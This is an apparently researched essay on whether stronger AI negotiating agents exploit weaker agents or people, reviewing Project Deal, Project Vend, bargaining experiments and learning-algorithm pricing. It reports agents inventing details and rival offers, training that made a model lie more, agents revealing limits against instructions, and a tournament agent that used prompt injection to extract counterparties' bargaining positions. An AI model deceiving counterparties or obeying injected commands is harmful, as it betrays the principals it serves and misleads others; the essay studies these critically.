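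In the survey, people also ranked the four bundles of things their agents had bought and sold. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus bundle higher and 11 ranked their Haiku bundle higher. If people had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time (p = 0.345). Opus users were 0.2 points more satisfied with individual deals on a seven-point scale (rough 95% range −0.3 to +0.7).

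The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reported that people with weaker agents "had no idea they were losing out". Anthropic wrote more cautiously that they didn't seem to notice, and even that finding partly reflects the small sample. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer the Opus bundle for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If 70% of all such users truly preferred it, a sample of 28 would reach that number only about half the time. The ranking is therefore compatible with no preference and also with a fairly strong one. The fairness ratings are better evidence that the disadvantage went unnoticed, subject to the problem with the scale.

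People may also have noticed and not cared much. With the average number of sales and purchases, the price effects come to about $14.50 per person. That is a meaningful part of a $100 budget, but it could easily matter less to someone than whether they got something they liked. In the real market, where everyone had Opus, one participant's agent bought the exact model of snowboard the participant already owned, and that purchase counts as a completed deal like any other.

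User satisfaction and complaints therefore can't replace a benchmark for measuring exploitation. The buyer who pays $92 in the invented sale may be content, since an ordinary shopper never sees the $86 deal that two equally strong agents would have reached. Participants in Project Deal saw four outcomes side by side and still rated both models' deals as equally fair. Users would probably complain about the duplicate snowboard and about purchases that went over budget, but not about a few dollars lost on each of a thousand sales. A complaint also doesn't necessarily mean that the user had the weaker agent, since eleven people preferred the bundle they got through Haiku.

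The participants' ignorance also affects whether "exploitation" is the right word, at least on Ferguson's account, where what the gaining side knew matters. The employees with Opus knew no more about the models than those with Haiku did, so it would be odd to accuse them of exploiting a colleague. Anthropic knew who had which model, but it was running an experiment in which the mixed markets didn't count. The accusation would be more plausible against a company that sold both models in a real market and could see that users of the cheaper one were systematically losing to users of the other.

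### Tough instructions

Some volunteers asked their agents to be pleasant, since they would be dealing with colleagues. Others asked theirs to open with low offers and bargain hard. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews to identify who had asked for aggressive bargaining, then compared those people's results with everyone else's.

Aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for asking price, the difference shrank to around $1 and was no longer statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more, which was also not significant. The agents were not simply ignoring their instructions. A volunteer called Rowan asked for an agent that wrote like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the agent did so throughout its advertisements and haggling.

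Anthropic concludes that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions, but the data are too limited to support that for buyers. Based on the p-value of 0.778, the rough 95% range for the effect of aggressive buying runs from a saving of $3.30 to an extra cost of $4.50, so it includes a saving larger than the $2.45 that Opus brought. People also chose whether to ask for toughness instead of being assigned it at random, so other differences between those who did and their colleagues could hide an effect. Anthropic notes some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies did affect how their agents performed.

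The setting probably reduced the effect of tough bargaining too. The volunteers were trading spare belongings with people they would meet again, and the company says it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. A firm that buys from strangers every day has more reason to press an advantage, and those strangers have more reason to guard against it. Price effects in other markets could therefore be larger or smaller than in this office.

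While arranging for someone to spend a free day with an employee's dog, an agent in Project Deal falsely said that it had replied slowly because it was busy moving house. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a person chatting online. No money was at stake, but in a sale the same habit of making up plausible details could lead an agent to invent a rival bidder, even if no one had told it to lie.

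### Trading books instead of money

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) is a more controlled sequel. Employees across six offices each brought in a book to give away and talked with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched, haggled and made deals on an open trading floor, aiming to get each person a summer read they would enjoy.

The main improvement was an independent record of what people wanted. Each participant ranked ten books, and the researchers compared that ranking with the agent's. The two rankings agreed on which book was preferred in 61% of the 45 possible pairs. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and it may be, but guessing would get 50%, and the agent would still have favoured the wrong book in nearly two choices out of five.

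Anthropic found that the agents traded well given what they knew, and that the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about their principals. An agent's ignorance of its own principal can look just like exploitation by the other side. Suppose the buyer in the invented sale values the item at only $85, but the buyer's agent believes the figure is $100. Two equally skilled agents split what they think is a $40 surplus and settle at $80. By the agents' figures, the index against an even split is zero. By the buyer's true valuation, the surplus is only $25 and the seller has taken $20 of it, or 80%, so the index is 30 points. The original $92 sale also scored 30 points, but in this one the seller's agent only agreed to what looked like an equal split.

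A study that relies on an agent's statement of its principal's limits will miss this kind of loss, and a study that looks only at the principal's final gain will wrongly attribute it to the counterparty. Project Swap asked the principals separately, which makes it possible to distinguish this loss from one the counterparty caused. Its rankings show which of two books a person prefers but not by how much, so they can't be used to calculate the total surplus or each person's share of it. If a trade moves one person from a ninth choice to an eighth and another from a fifth to a first, both benefit, but the rankings don't show who gained more.

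The researchers then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Project Deal had only four markets, so its results depended a lot on luck, such as which agent happened to get the first turn. The re-runs averaged much of that out. The researchers also set the instructions themselves, so the results no longer depended on what kind of person asks for a tough agent. The model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

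This supports the conclusion more strongly than Project Deal could, but only for the instructions that the researchers tried. In Liang and Xu's game, instructions about patience mattered more than the model did. The re-runs also relied on the preferences of the same people, all employees of one AI company. Every agent was a Claude, so the result may not carry over to deals between different companies' models.

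## Do AI agents take more from humans?

A person who feels cheated may refuse a deal that would leave them better off. Economists study this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. If the players cared only about money, the second would accept any positive amount, so the first would offer as little as possible.

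People rarely play this way. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers. The average offer was 40.4% of the money, and responders rejected 16.2% of offers. *Ultimatum game* (Tisserand) later found an average offer of 42.3%, using 97 results. Average offers in single studies ranged from 26% among 21 people in Peru to 51% among 11 in Japan. Responders reject less often when the offer is a larger share or when more money is at stake.

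In the invented sale, suppose the seller makes one final offer. A price of $84 leaves the buyer 40% of the surplus and gives the seller a gain of $24. A price of $92 would raise the seller's gain to $32, but it's worth charging only if at least three in four buyers still accept. Refusing it would cost the buyer $8 and the seller $32. The prospect of refusal protects even buyers who would never refuse, as long as the seller can't tell which ones they are. One worry about personalised pricing is that sellers could. When the second player can't refuse, people give away only about 28% on average. Proposers' generosity in the ultimatum game therefore seems to come partly from fairness and partly from caution.

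### A comparison without contact

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares how 216 people, two language models and a purpose-built program play the same trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has their own private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and $1. Players take turns proposing swaps, with nine proposals in total, and keep any increase in the value of their chips. For example, if one player values blue chips at 20 cents and another values them at 90, the first can give the second a blue chip in return for a green one. The first player then gains 30 cents and the second gains 40.

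The program was a Bayesian agent. It started with probabilities for the other players' values and revised them after each acceptance or refusal, then proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. Groups of these agents reached 74% to 80% of the greatest possible surplus, depending on the number of colours. With three colours, people reached 59% and GPT-4o reached 62%. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 42% to 45% across the versions.

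People and GPT-4o got similar totals in different ways. People mostly offered about as many chips as they asked for. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and other copies of the same model readily accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered, and the other players often refused.

People traded only with people, and each kind of agent traded only with its own kind. The scores are totals for whole groups, so they show that three Bayesian agents create more surplus together than three people do, but not that a Bayesian agent would take anything from a person. A Bayesian agent might even do badly against a person, because it is programmed to assume that others accept any trade that profits them. If a person refused a profitable but stingy offer, the agent would misestimate that person's values. GPT-4o's generosity worked among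 copies of itself, but a tougher human trader could probably have profited from it. Both language models date from May 2024, so these results are weak evidence of how current models trade.

In *Choose Your Agent*, some of the same researchers (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) later gave 243 people playing this game access to an AI adviser that suggests trades, a coach that comments on them, or a delegate that trades alone. The underlying agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, outperformed people when agents filled all three seats. Delegates raised the surplus of unassisted counterparts by 21.6% because they proposed better trades.

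That is good evidence that a stronger agent doesn't have to leave people worse off. But their share of the total may still have fallen if the total grew faster than their own gains.

### People against language models

People already haggle with AI in some markets. The fashion retailer ASOS has used a bargaining bot called Nibble, and MIT Sloan (2026) reports that Maersk and Vodafone, like Walmart, use AI agents on a large scale to make deals with suppliers.

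The clearest case of an AI agent taking more than humans comes from *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), whose participants were business students finishing a negotiation course at an elite American university. In one exercise, students sold a property to GPT-5, exchanging free-form messages for up to six rounds. GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus in the 68 sessions of the main analysis, which gives an exploitation index of about 10 points relative to an even split. A buyer's agent that took the same share in the invented sale would pay about $75.90.

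But GPT-5 was always the buyer, and no pair of students negotiated the same sale with each other. So some of the 10 points could come from the buyer's role, which has strongly affected results in negotiations between models. The stakes were also modest: course credit, feedback and a cash lottery.

The advantage disappeared in a second exercise, where students negotiated a job offer with several terms. GPT-5 took 46.2%, which was not statistically different from an even split in 40 sessions. This time the researchers randomised the roles, and the students had just been coached on this kind of negotiation. Either change, or the task itself, could explain the weaker result. Ordinary shoppers, who have had neither the course nor the coaching, might well do worse than these students.

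In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) ran a stricter comparison in a laboratory in Osaka, with 78 participants and real payments. Pairs had up to three turns to divide 100 points. If the second player rejected the first player's offer, they made a counteroffer, and if that was rejected too, the first player made a final offer. Each further turn multiplied the first player's points by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4.

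Two purely self-interested players would reason backwards from the last turn, when the first player could keep all 100 points. Discounting makes those points worth 60 to the first player one turn earlier, so the second player would have to offer 60 then and would keep 40. Those 40 points are worth 16 to the second player in the opening turn, so the first player should open by offering 16.

GPT-5.4 almost always offered 40. People offered 41.7 on average to other people and 38.2 to the model. In a third condition, the model's earnings in a game could determine another participant's payment.

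| The other player | People's average opening offer | People's acceptance of offers below half | Points for people moving first | Points for people moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 41.7 | 85.3% | 51.4 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.2 | 86.0% | 56.3 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5.4, earnings could go to a person | 38.3 | 97.6% | 55.7 | 40.2 |

People who moved first earned about 5 points more against GPT-5.4 than against another person. By a rough calculation, more than half of this gain came from talks failing less often (1.9% with the model, 8.5% between people). People also took a larger share of the points in completed deals, 62.4% against the model and 57.5% against another person. When GPT-5.4 moved first, its offers and people's acceptance rate imply that it earned at least 51 points a round, about what people earned when moving first against one another. People who moved second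 did slightly worse against GPT-5.4 than against a person.

GPT-5.4 kept 60 points in this game, not noticeably more than a human would have kept. That was 10 more than an even split gives and 24 fewer than self-interested play predicts, so whether it took a lot depends on the benchmark.

People refused low offers from GPT-5.4 about as often as low offers from other people, so the threat of refusal still protected them. That protection weakened when the model's earnings could go to someone else. Commercial agents nearly always act for someone, so refusal may protect people less against them, although a shopper may feel less sympathy for a retailer than for another student. GPT-5.4 itself refused about 17% of offers below half in the ordinary condition. Each refusal cost it more than its counteroffer could recover, so an AI agent doesn't necessarily accept every profitable deal for its principal.

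Other experiments have had mixed results. According to the review by Fu and colleagues, Borthakur and colleagues (2025) found that people rejected disadvantageous offers from AI more often than similar offers from humans. The review also describes supply-chain negotiations by Chen and Huang (2026), in which human retailers mostly did about as well against language models as against people. But the models got higher wholesale prices when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers.

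The Osaka players exchanged only offers, so GPT-5.4 could not talk anyone into a worse deal. Conversation may give models a larger advantage. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But people who are haggling, unlike people asked for a donation, expect pressure and have a price in mind. The property sale is more direct evidence, and its 10-point gap is much smaller than the donation result might suggest.

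### A penalty for the label

People's lower offers to GPT-5.4 could be a response to how it bargains or to the fact that it is an AI. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) isolated the second cause by labelling each opponent "Human" or "AI" on screen while people made every decision. Players did not know their own label. In groups of three, 2,234 people divided 12 points over ten rounds, and any two players could make a deal without the third.

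In mixed groups, AI-labelled players earned 72.5 pence a round, about 18% less than the 87.9 pence earned by human-labelled players. When human-labelled players faced one opponent of each kind, their opening proposals gave 3.3 points to the human-labelled opponent and 2.4 to the AI-labelled one. Groups also left AI-labelled players out of deals slightly more often, but worse terms explained about 71% of the earnings gap.

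The gap was 14.8 pence when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person, almost as large as the 16.0 pence gap for an independent AI. So a principal may get worse terms simply because the other side knows that an AI agent is bargaining. An even split between a person and a disclosed AI agent therefore doesn't show equal skill, since the agent may have had to overcome this penalty. A rule requiring agents to identify themselves would help people know whom they are dealing with, but principals would have a financial reason to break it.

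### Customers who talk a shop into losses

People can also exploit an AI agent by persuading it to act against its principal. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco lunchroom. Employees talked it into selling goods, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. If the seller's agent in the invented sale agreed to $50, the buyer would gain $50, or 125% of the surplus, and the seller would lose $10. Against an even split, the buyer's exploitation index would be 75 points, far above any score GPT-5 reached against the students.

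Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs then gave the shop newer models and better tools, including a record of what each item had cost. They also added a second agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. The chief executive contributed little to this. It approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused, and while discounts fell, refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them helped more.

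The improved shop handled honest customers well but remained vulnerable to determined ones. Staff tried to buy gold bars below the market price, and one convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. Anthropic also let reporters in the Wall Street Journal newsroom try the shop, and they found creative ways to get free goods. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems arose because the models were trained to be helpful and so did business like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

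These customers were trying to break the system, partly for fun, and most shoppers would not put in that much effort. The stories therefore don't show how much an ordinary AI shop would lose. But when a shop serves thousands of people, only one of them has to find a trick and publish it for others to use. The experiment also used models from 2025, and later ones may be harder to fool. It does show that a model can handle routine trade well and still be easy to exploit, so the person is not always the weaker party.

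The process condition also applies to customers. Asking an agent for a discount is ordinary bargaining, even if the agent grants one it should have refused. Inventing a departmental vote to get the discount would be a lie, whether the victim is a person or a company's software.

### The instructions people write

Even if everyone had the same model, some people would get worse deals because they instruct it less well. Imas, Lee and Misra tested this in *Agentic Interactions* with the sale of a used Toyota Camry. The seller could get $18,000 by trading the car in, and the buyer could get a similar one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal created a surplus of $4,000. This surplus is 100 times the one in the invented sale, and a $92 deal there corresponds to a price of $21,200 here.

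Each participant wrote one set of instructions for a buyer's agent and another for a seller's agent. They could test their instructions as often as they liked, and their bonus depended on the surplus their agents won. Everyone had the same information and the same goal, so the results can't be explained by some people caring less about money. The agents then negotiated with other participants' agents, and a separate group of people negotiated the same sale in person.

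*Agentic Interactions* found that deals between agents varied at least as much as deals between people. Participants' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents had no access to them. A numerical representation of the wording of participants' instructions explained 63%. Gender and personality helped to predict who did well, but sometimes in the opposite direction from negotiations between people. The paper calls the underlying skill "machine fluency", meaning the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues one's actual goal.

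Delegating to AI agents may also make even splits less common. eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets* reports that about 35% of deals between people were even splits, compared with about 14% of deals between agents. This summary is weaker evidence than the researchers' own figures because eLLMo sells simulated buyers and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

Imas and colleagues also found that better models made little difference, whereas in Anthropic's Project Deal the model mattered and requests for aggressive bargaining had no significant effect. The results may differ because a request to be tough is only a small part of what instructions can contain, while Imas and colleagues' participants wrote whole strategies, with money depending on the result. Upgrading both sides at once can also hide an advantage that would appear if only one side had the better model.

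The finding complicates the equal-capability baseline, because two copies of one model are not equally capable negotiators if one has a careful strategy and the other has been told only to get a good price. An experimenter has to give both sides equally good instructions to isolate the effect of the model. But measuring what a particular person loses in practice requires using the instructions that person would write, and much of that loss may have nothing to do with the model.

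### Could agents protect consumers?

Page (2026) argues in *Will AI stop us getting ripped off?* that AI will make it harder for firms to take advantage of their customers, because much exploitation depends on limited time and attention. People pay for subscriptions that are easy to start and tedious to cancel, and they accept contracts they haven't read. Page cites a study that tracked 48,154 visitors to 90 software companies and found that at most 0.2% of potential buyers opened the licence agreement for even a second. An agent can read the contract, compare the alternatives and complete the cancellation process.

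The economist Peter Diamond showed that small obstacles to comparing prices can raise prices a lot. Suppose every shop charges $80, and a customer values the time and trouble of visiting another shop at $2. A shop can then charge $81.50 without losing the customers who are already there. Every other shop can do the same, so prices rise until they reach what a seller without competitors would charge. If the time and trouble were worth only 20 cents, prices would reach the same level in smaller steps. Making search a little easier would therefore not prevent the increase in this model, but an agent that compared several prices for every purchase could.

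In the invented sale, searching for other offers could easily be worth more to the buyer than bargaining skill. An agent that finds the $70 offer its principal missed saves $22 on the $92 purchase. A bargaining advantage like GPT-5's over the students is worth about 10% of the $40 surplus, or $4. For most shopping, a mediocre negotiator that always checks other sellers could be the better agent, especially since most shops don't haggle.

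But agents do not always search well. Those in the Magentic Marketplace simulations strongly favoured the first proposal they received, so a shopper who relied on one could still miss better offers. People may also be reluctant to hand over control. In the trading game with AI assistants, 44% of participants preferred the adviser and only 19% the delegate, although only access to the delegate significantly raised the groups' total surplus. Participants with advisers or coaches often changed or ignored good suggestions.

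The people agents could help most may not get the most help. Someone with little time to compare contracts may also have little time to write good instructions. But a request such as "cancel this subscription" takes much less skill to write than a negotiating strategy, so agents may narrow differences between people in routine tasks even if they preserve them in bargaining.

None of these experiments gave agents to some shoppers and compared what they and other shoppers paid in real shops, so Page's prediction remains plausible but untested. Such a trial would also have to track how prices change for shoppers without agents. If enough customers compare prices automatically, a shop that charges everyone the same has to lower its price for everyone, but a shop that can recognise who has no agent can keep charging those customers $92.

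## How does the stronger agent get the better terms?

A seller's agent can get $92 instead of $80 by opening high and conceding slowly, using what it knows about the buyer, misleading the buyer's agent, manipulating the model behind that agent, or taking advantage of how that agent learns. Because the process condition for exploitation concerns how an agent gets its deal, each method has to be judged separately. The evidence that these methods work is also much stronger for some than for others.

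### Opening offers and concessions

Suppose the seller's agent opens at $100, the buyer's agent opens at $60, and both concede at the same rate. They meet at $80. If the seller's agent opens at $124 instead, they meet at $92. The seller's cost and the buyer's valuation haven't changed, but each extra dollar in the opening demand adds 50 cents to the price. The buyer's agent could have cancelled the effect by opening at $36.

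Psychologists call the influence of a first number "anchoring." Following the first number can be reasonable, because sellers with high costs tend to ask for more, so the number gives some information about their costs. Anchoring becomes a weakness when an agent follows the number and neglects what its principal wants.

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found signs of this weakness in simulated car sales. The agents negotiated ten terms, including price, delivery, warranty and interior, and the researchers randomly varied how much each term mattered to each side. In 123 trials with a sedan, the final price was strongly associated with the first price proposed and only weakly with how much either side cared about price. A good negotiator would concede other terms to get a lower price for a buyer who cares mostly about price. The researchers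 did not randomize the opening prices, so the association doesn't prove that opening prices influenced final prices.

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, compared four small OpenAI models with people in the sale of a house. The seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000, which leaves a surplus of $10,000. People typically settled at $230,000, an even split. Each model negotiated with itself 100 times, and the splits were much less even:

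| Negotiators | Median price | Seller's surplus share | Same share in the invented sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 50% | $80.00 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 35% | $74.00 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 13% | $65.20 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0% | $60.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0% | $60.00 |

When the agents could exchange only numbers, median prices barely changed, so persuasive language does not explain the low prices. Some of the sellers' agents revealed their minimum price early, against their instructions. The buyer's prompts for a later part of the study included a target price of $225,000, the seller's minimum. If the first part used the same target, the buyers' agents were aiming for the seller's minimum without having to work it out.

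To describe how agents concede, Shah and colleagues fitted a curve to each side's offers:

offer = *d* + *b* tanh(*ax* − *c*)

Here *x* is the turn number, and tanh is a function that rises in an S shape. The curve is centred on *d*, *b* is half the distance the agent is willing to move, *a* sets how sharply it moves, and *c* sets when it moves. Most of the movement happens over about 1.32/|*a*| turns. The study's rigidity index is the fraction of the talks outside that stretch. With *a* = 0.5 and six turns, for example, the agent makes most of its concessions over 2.64 turns, so the index is 0.56.

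Human buyers held firm for most of the talks and then conceded quickly, which gave them a score of 0.64. Buyers on GPT-4.1-mini conceded steadily throughout and scored 0.008. They still got the whole surplus because sellers on the same model came down to their minimum. How an agent concedes is therefore a poor guide to its results unless the counterparty's concessions are also known.

The models also responded badly to bargaining power. In one scenario the seller had plenty of interested buyers and no hurry, and in another the seller had to sell. With o4-mini on both sides and full details of the house, the median price was $226,300 for the seller in the strong position and $235,000 for the desperate one. A capable opponent could profit from a model that concedes more when its position is strong than when it is weak, but the study did not pair different models.

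None of this makes an ambitious opening offer unfair. The other side can see the number and reject it, and an agent that asks for $124 has not said anything false. But the offer would be unfair if the seller asked for $1,000 because it knew that a particular model always splits the difference, since that is much closer to exploiting a defect than to bargaining hard.

### Knowing more than the other side

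In experiments by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, agents that knew both reservation prices ended up with the smaller share, even though a seller that knows the buyer would pay $100 can hold out for $99. The pattern of offers helps explain why. The uninformed agents knew only a range for the other side's limit and opened near the end that suited them. In about two-thirds of trials, their first offer was beyond anything the other side could accept, compared with 5–7% of trials for agents with full information. Not knowing the limit worked like a commitment to a tough position, and the informed agents seemed to settle for less because they knew a profitable deal existed.

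The car negotiations had a similar result. Cosentino and colleagues gave some agents a ranked list of the other side's priorities. They scored outcomes on a scale where zero is as good for a side as walking away and one is that side's ideal contract.

| Who had the other side's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | Talks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
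| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller's agent had the list, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. Judging by the reported standard errors, the buyer's gain is very unlikely to be chance, but the seller's loss could be. If these averages cover only completed deals, as they do in the study's second experiment, counting failed talks as zero raises the seller's loss to about 0.07 and eliminates the buyer's gain.

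The agents had understood the lists. In their written reasoning, they identified the other side's priorities correctly and early, but sellers mostly used this knowledge to please the buyer. If the two sides wanted different car models or interiors, for example, buyers usually got their way, and sellers who gave in got almost no more money than sellers who didn't. The researchers then required agents to name something they wanted in return for each concession. Among informed agents, this raised the failure rate from 13% to 20% and did not make the contracts more efficient.

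Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, found a case in which information did seem to help. A supplier and a purchaser had ten rounds to agree on a price. In one version the item cost the supplier $40 and was worth up to $120 to the purchaser, and in the other the figures were $70 and $150, so the surplus was $80 in both. The researchers measured exploitation by the supplier's share of the surplus:

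*I* = (*p* − *c*)/(*m* − *c*)

where *p* is the price, *c* the supplier's cost and *m* the most the purchaser would pay. The invented $92 sale scores 0.8. This index has no separate benchmark, so an even split scores 0.5 instead of zero.

The supplier's agent started with no special information. In later conditions it got a vague hint that the purchaser was in a hurry, then confirmation of the hurry and of the lack of other suppliers, and finally the purchaser's maximum price. The index was highest with all of this information, at 0.56 in the first version and 0.68 in the second. Measured against an even split, those are exploitation indices of 6 and 18 points, which is modest for a seller that knows the most it could charge.

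More information did not raise the index steadily. The vague hint slightly lowered it in the first version and raised it in the second. In the second version, agreement almost disappeared when the supplier knew that the purchaser was desperate but not what it could pay. One plausible reason is that the supplier had grounds to demand more but, without knowing the purchaser's limit, couldn't aim just below it. But with only about three runs per condition, chance could easily explain these differences. The index also leaves out failed talks, even though a purchaser that badly needs the item may be hurt most by them.

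In all three studies, an information advantage was worth much less than theory predicts. That could change quickly, because the agents already understand the information but fail to use it. The process condition depends more on how an agent got its information and what it does with it, because having better information is not unfair in itself. For example, tricking a buyer's agent into revealing a confidential limit goes beyond ordinary preparation such as reading the buyer's public reviews.

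### Deception and credulity

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also measured how honest the agents were and how readily they believed each other. In each of up to six rounds, both agents sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. Another model, GPT-5.2, then read the transcript with both true reservation prices in front of it and gave two scores:

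| Score | Honesty about one's own limit | Credulity towards the other side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lies outright | Ignores the other side's claims |
| 1 | Misleads without a literal lie | Engages but is sceptical |
| 2 | Withholds information | Weighs claims critically |
| 3 | Is open but pursues its own interest | Tends to trust |
| 4 | Helps even at its own expense | Trusts fully, even at its own expense |

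Informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty, and the uninformed agents facing them averaged between 2.2 and 2.7 for credulity. In one negotiation over a bag of rice, the seller's limit was $1.29 and its agent called $1.95 a fair price. A second model, GLM 5.2, rescored 11,760 trials and ranked the experiments almost identically, although it recorded outright lies more often. For the human check, one of the researchers scored only 20 trials.

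The informed side in these negotiations between untrained agents lied but still got less than half of the surplus. This doesn't show that lying is useless, because the same agents also conceded too much. All five models in the study earned about the same on average, but that doesn't show whether lying helps either, because each model negotiated only with itself. Whatever its seller gained by lying, its buyer lost, so every model was bound to average about half of the surplus.

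Training made deception look more profitable. The researchers rewarded a small model, Qwen3-8B, only for its own share of the surplus. Training it as a buyer moved the price in its favour by about 45% of the surplus, and training it as a seller moved the price by 35% to 47%, depending on the method. The 47% shift is worth $18.80 in the invented sale. With the seller training that produced this shift, the average price exceeded what the item was worth to the buyer. Honesty fell by 0.35 points for the trained buyer and by up to 0.72 for the trained seller, although nothing in the training rewarded lying.

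To measure the effect of messages, the researchers blocked them and let agents exchange only prices. The trained buyer's advantage fell from about 22% of the surplus to 1%. The trained seller kept its better prices but reached a deal in only 2.5% of its negotiations, down from 63%. So the buyer's gains came from what it wrote, while the seller relied on aggressive offers that the other side rarely accepted without accompanying text. Because the test removed both true and false messages, it doesn't isolate the effect of lying. Removing only the false statements would measure that better.

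Whether such statements are unfair depends partly on what they are about. An agent loses points on the honesty scale for overstating the lowest price it would accept, but the American Bar Association's rule allows lawyers to do this. An agent could therefore score badly without doing anything forbidden to a lawyer. A false claim about a product's condition or a rival buyer would fail the process condition whatever the agent's honesty score.

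Agents sometimes invent alternatives. In the house negotiations, Shah and colleagues found that o4-mini made up an outside option 7% of the time, GPT-4.1-nano 5% and people 3%. They did not estimate how much this changed the price. At a rate of 7%, an agent that handled a hundred thousand sales would invent thousands of offers, and the buyers' agents could seldom check them.

### A tournament of instructions

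*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that produced the largest collection of negotiations between AI agents. Participants wrote instructions for an agent, and each agent negotiated with all the others over a chair, a flat rental and a job offer. According to MIT Sloan, the version published in 2026 covers more than 180,000 negotiations, with participants from more than 40 countries. In the first version, which covers about 120,000, every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so only its instructions could make one agent stronger than another.

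The researchers had a model rate how warm and how dominant each set of instructions was. Warm agents were friendly and showed understanding of the other side's needs. They reached more deals, and in negotiations with several terms they earned more overall. But when a deal was reached, warm agents got less of it and dominant agents got more. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two sellers each have an item that cost them $60. A warm seller that closes 90% of its negotiations at $78 earns an average of $16.20 per negotiation, while a cold one that closes 70% at $82 earns $15.40.

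Some agents tried to manipulate the models they negotiated with. The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, which means writing text that the other model treats as a command. It got its counterparties to reveal their bargaining positions, then pressed them for terms close to their limits. Those counterparties rated the experience very poorly, placing the agent in the bottom 4% on that measure. Its author reported working for a company that sells AI negotiation services to large firms.

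The agent with the best combined result was told to work out its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before making an offer, and to protect that analysis from the other agent. It reached agreement in 81% of its talks and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed, the 99th for value created and the 97th for the other side's satisfaction. Manipulation brought the top rank for value claimed, but ordinary preparation came close. The ranks don't show how many points separated the two. GPT-4o-mini is also an old, small model that may have been unusually easy to manipulate.

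Prompt injection clearly fails the process condition, because the buyer authorised the agent to bargain with the seller, not to follow the seller's orders. A transcript can also show how injection differs from persuasion. After reading it, the buyer would probably still accept a good argument as a reason to pay more, but no buyer would see such a reason in a command that made the agent reveal its price limit.

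### Buyers that learn predictably

Some agents, such as programs that bid for online advertising, make the same kind of purchase thousands of times and learn from the results. Many of them use no-regret algorithms. Regret is the difference between what the program earned and what it would have earned by sticking to the best single option from the start. A no-regret algorithm keeps this difference small relative to the number of rounds. Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) proved in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* that a seller can still take almost everything from a large class of these algorithms.

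The vulnerable algorithms are mean-based, meaning they nearly always choose the option with the best total so far. Suppose the invented sale takes place 100 times, and each time the buyer's program either buys or doesn't. The seller charges $60 in each of the first 50 rounds, so the program gains $40 each time and builds up a total of $2,000. The seller then charges $140, which is $40 more than the item is worth to the buyer. The program keeps buying because its total from buying stays positive until the last round, which brings it to zero. The average price is $100, and the seller has taken the whole $4,000 surplus. The program has no regret, since never buying would also have earned it nothing.

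In this simple case the seller did not need the trick, because it knew the buyer's valuation and could have charged $99 every time. The trick matters when the seller doesn't know how much the item is worth to the buyer in a given round. Braverman and colleagues give an example, restated here in dollars over 120 rounds. The item costs the seller nothing. It is worth $25 to the buyer in half of the rounds, $50 in a quarter and $100 in a quarter, and the buyer's program keeps a separate record for each value. The best fixed price earns the seller an average of $25 a round, or $3,000 in total.

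Now the seller gives the item away for 60 rounds and then charges $100. When the item is worth $100, the program always buys. When it is worth $50, the program gains $50 each time in the free rounds and loses $50 each time afterward, so it keeps buying to the end. When it is worth $25, the program gains $25 each time in the free rounds and loses $75 each time afterward, so it stops buying after round 80. The seller earns $2,000 between rounds 61 and 80, when the program always buys, and another $2,000 in the last 40 rounds, when it buys half the time.

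| What the seller does | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|
| Charges the best fixed price | $3,000 |
| Lowers the minimum bid over time, against a program that never bids above its value | $3,500 |
| Gives the item away, then charges $100 | $4,000 |
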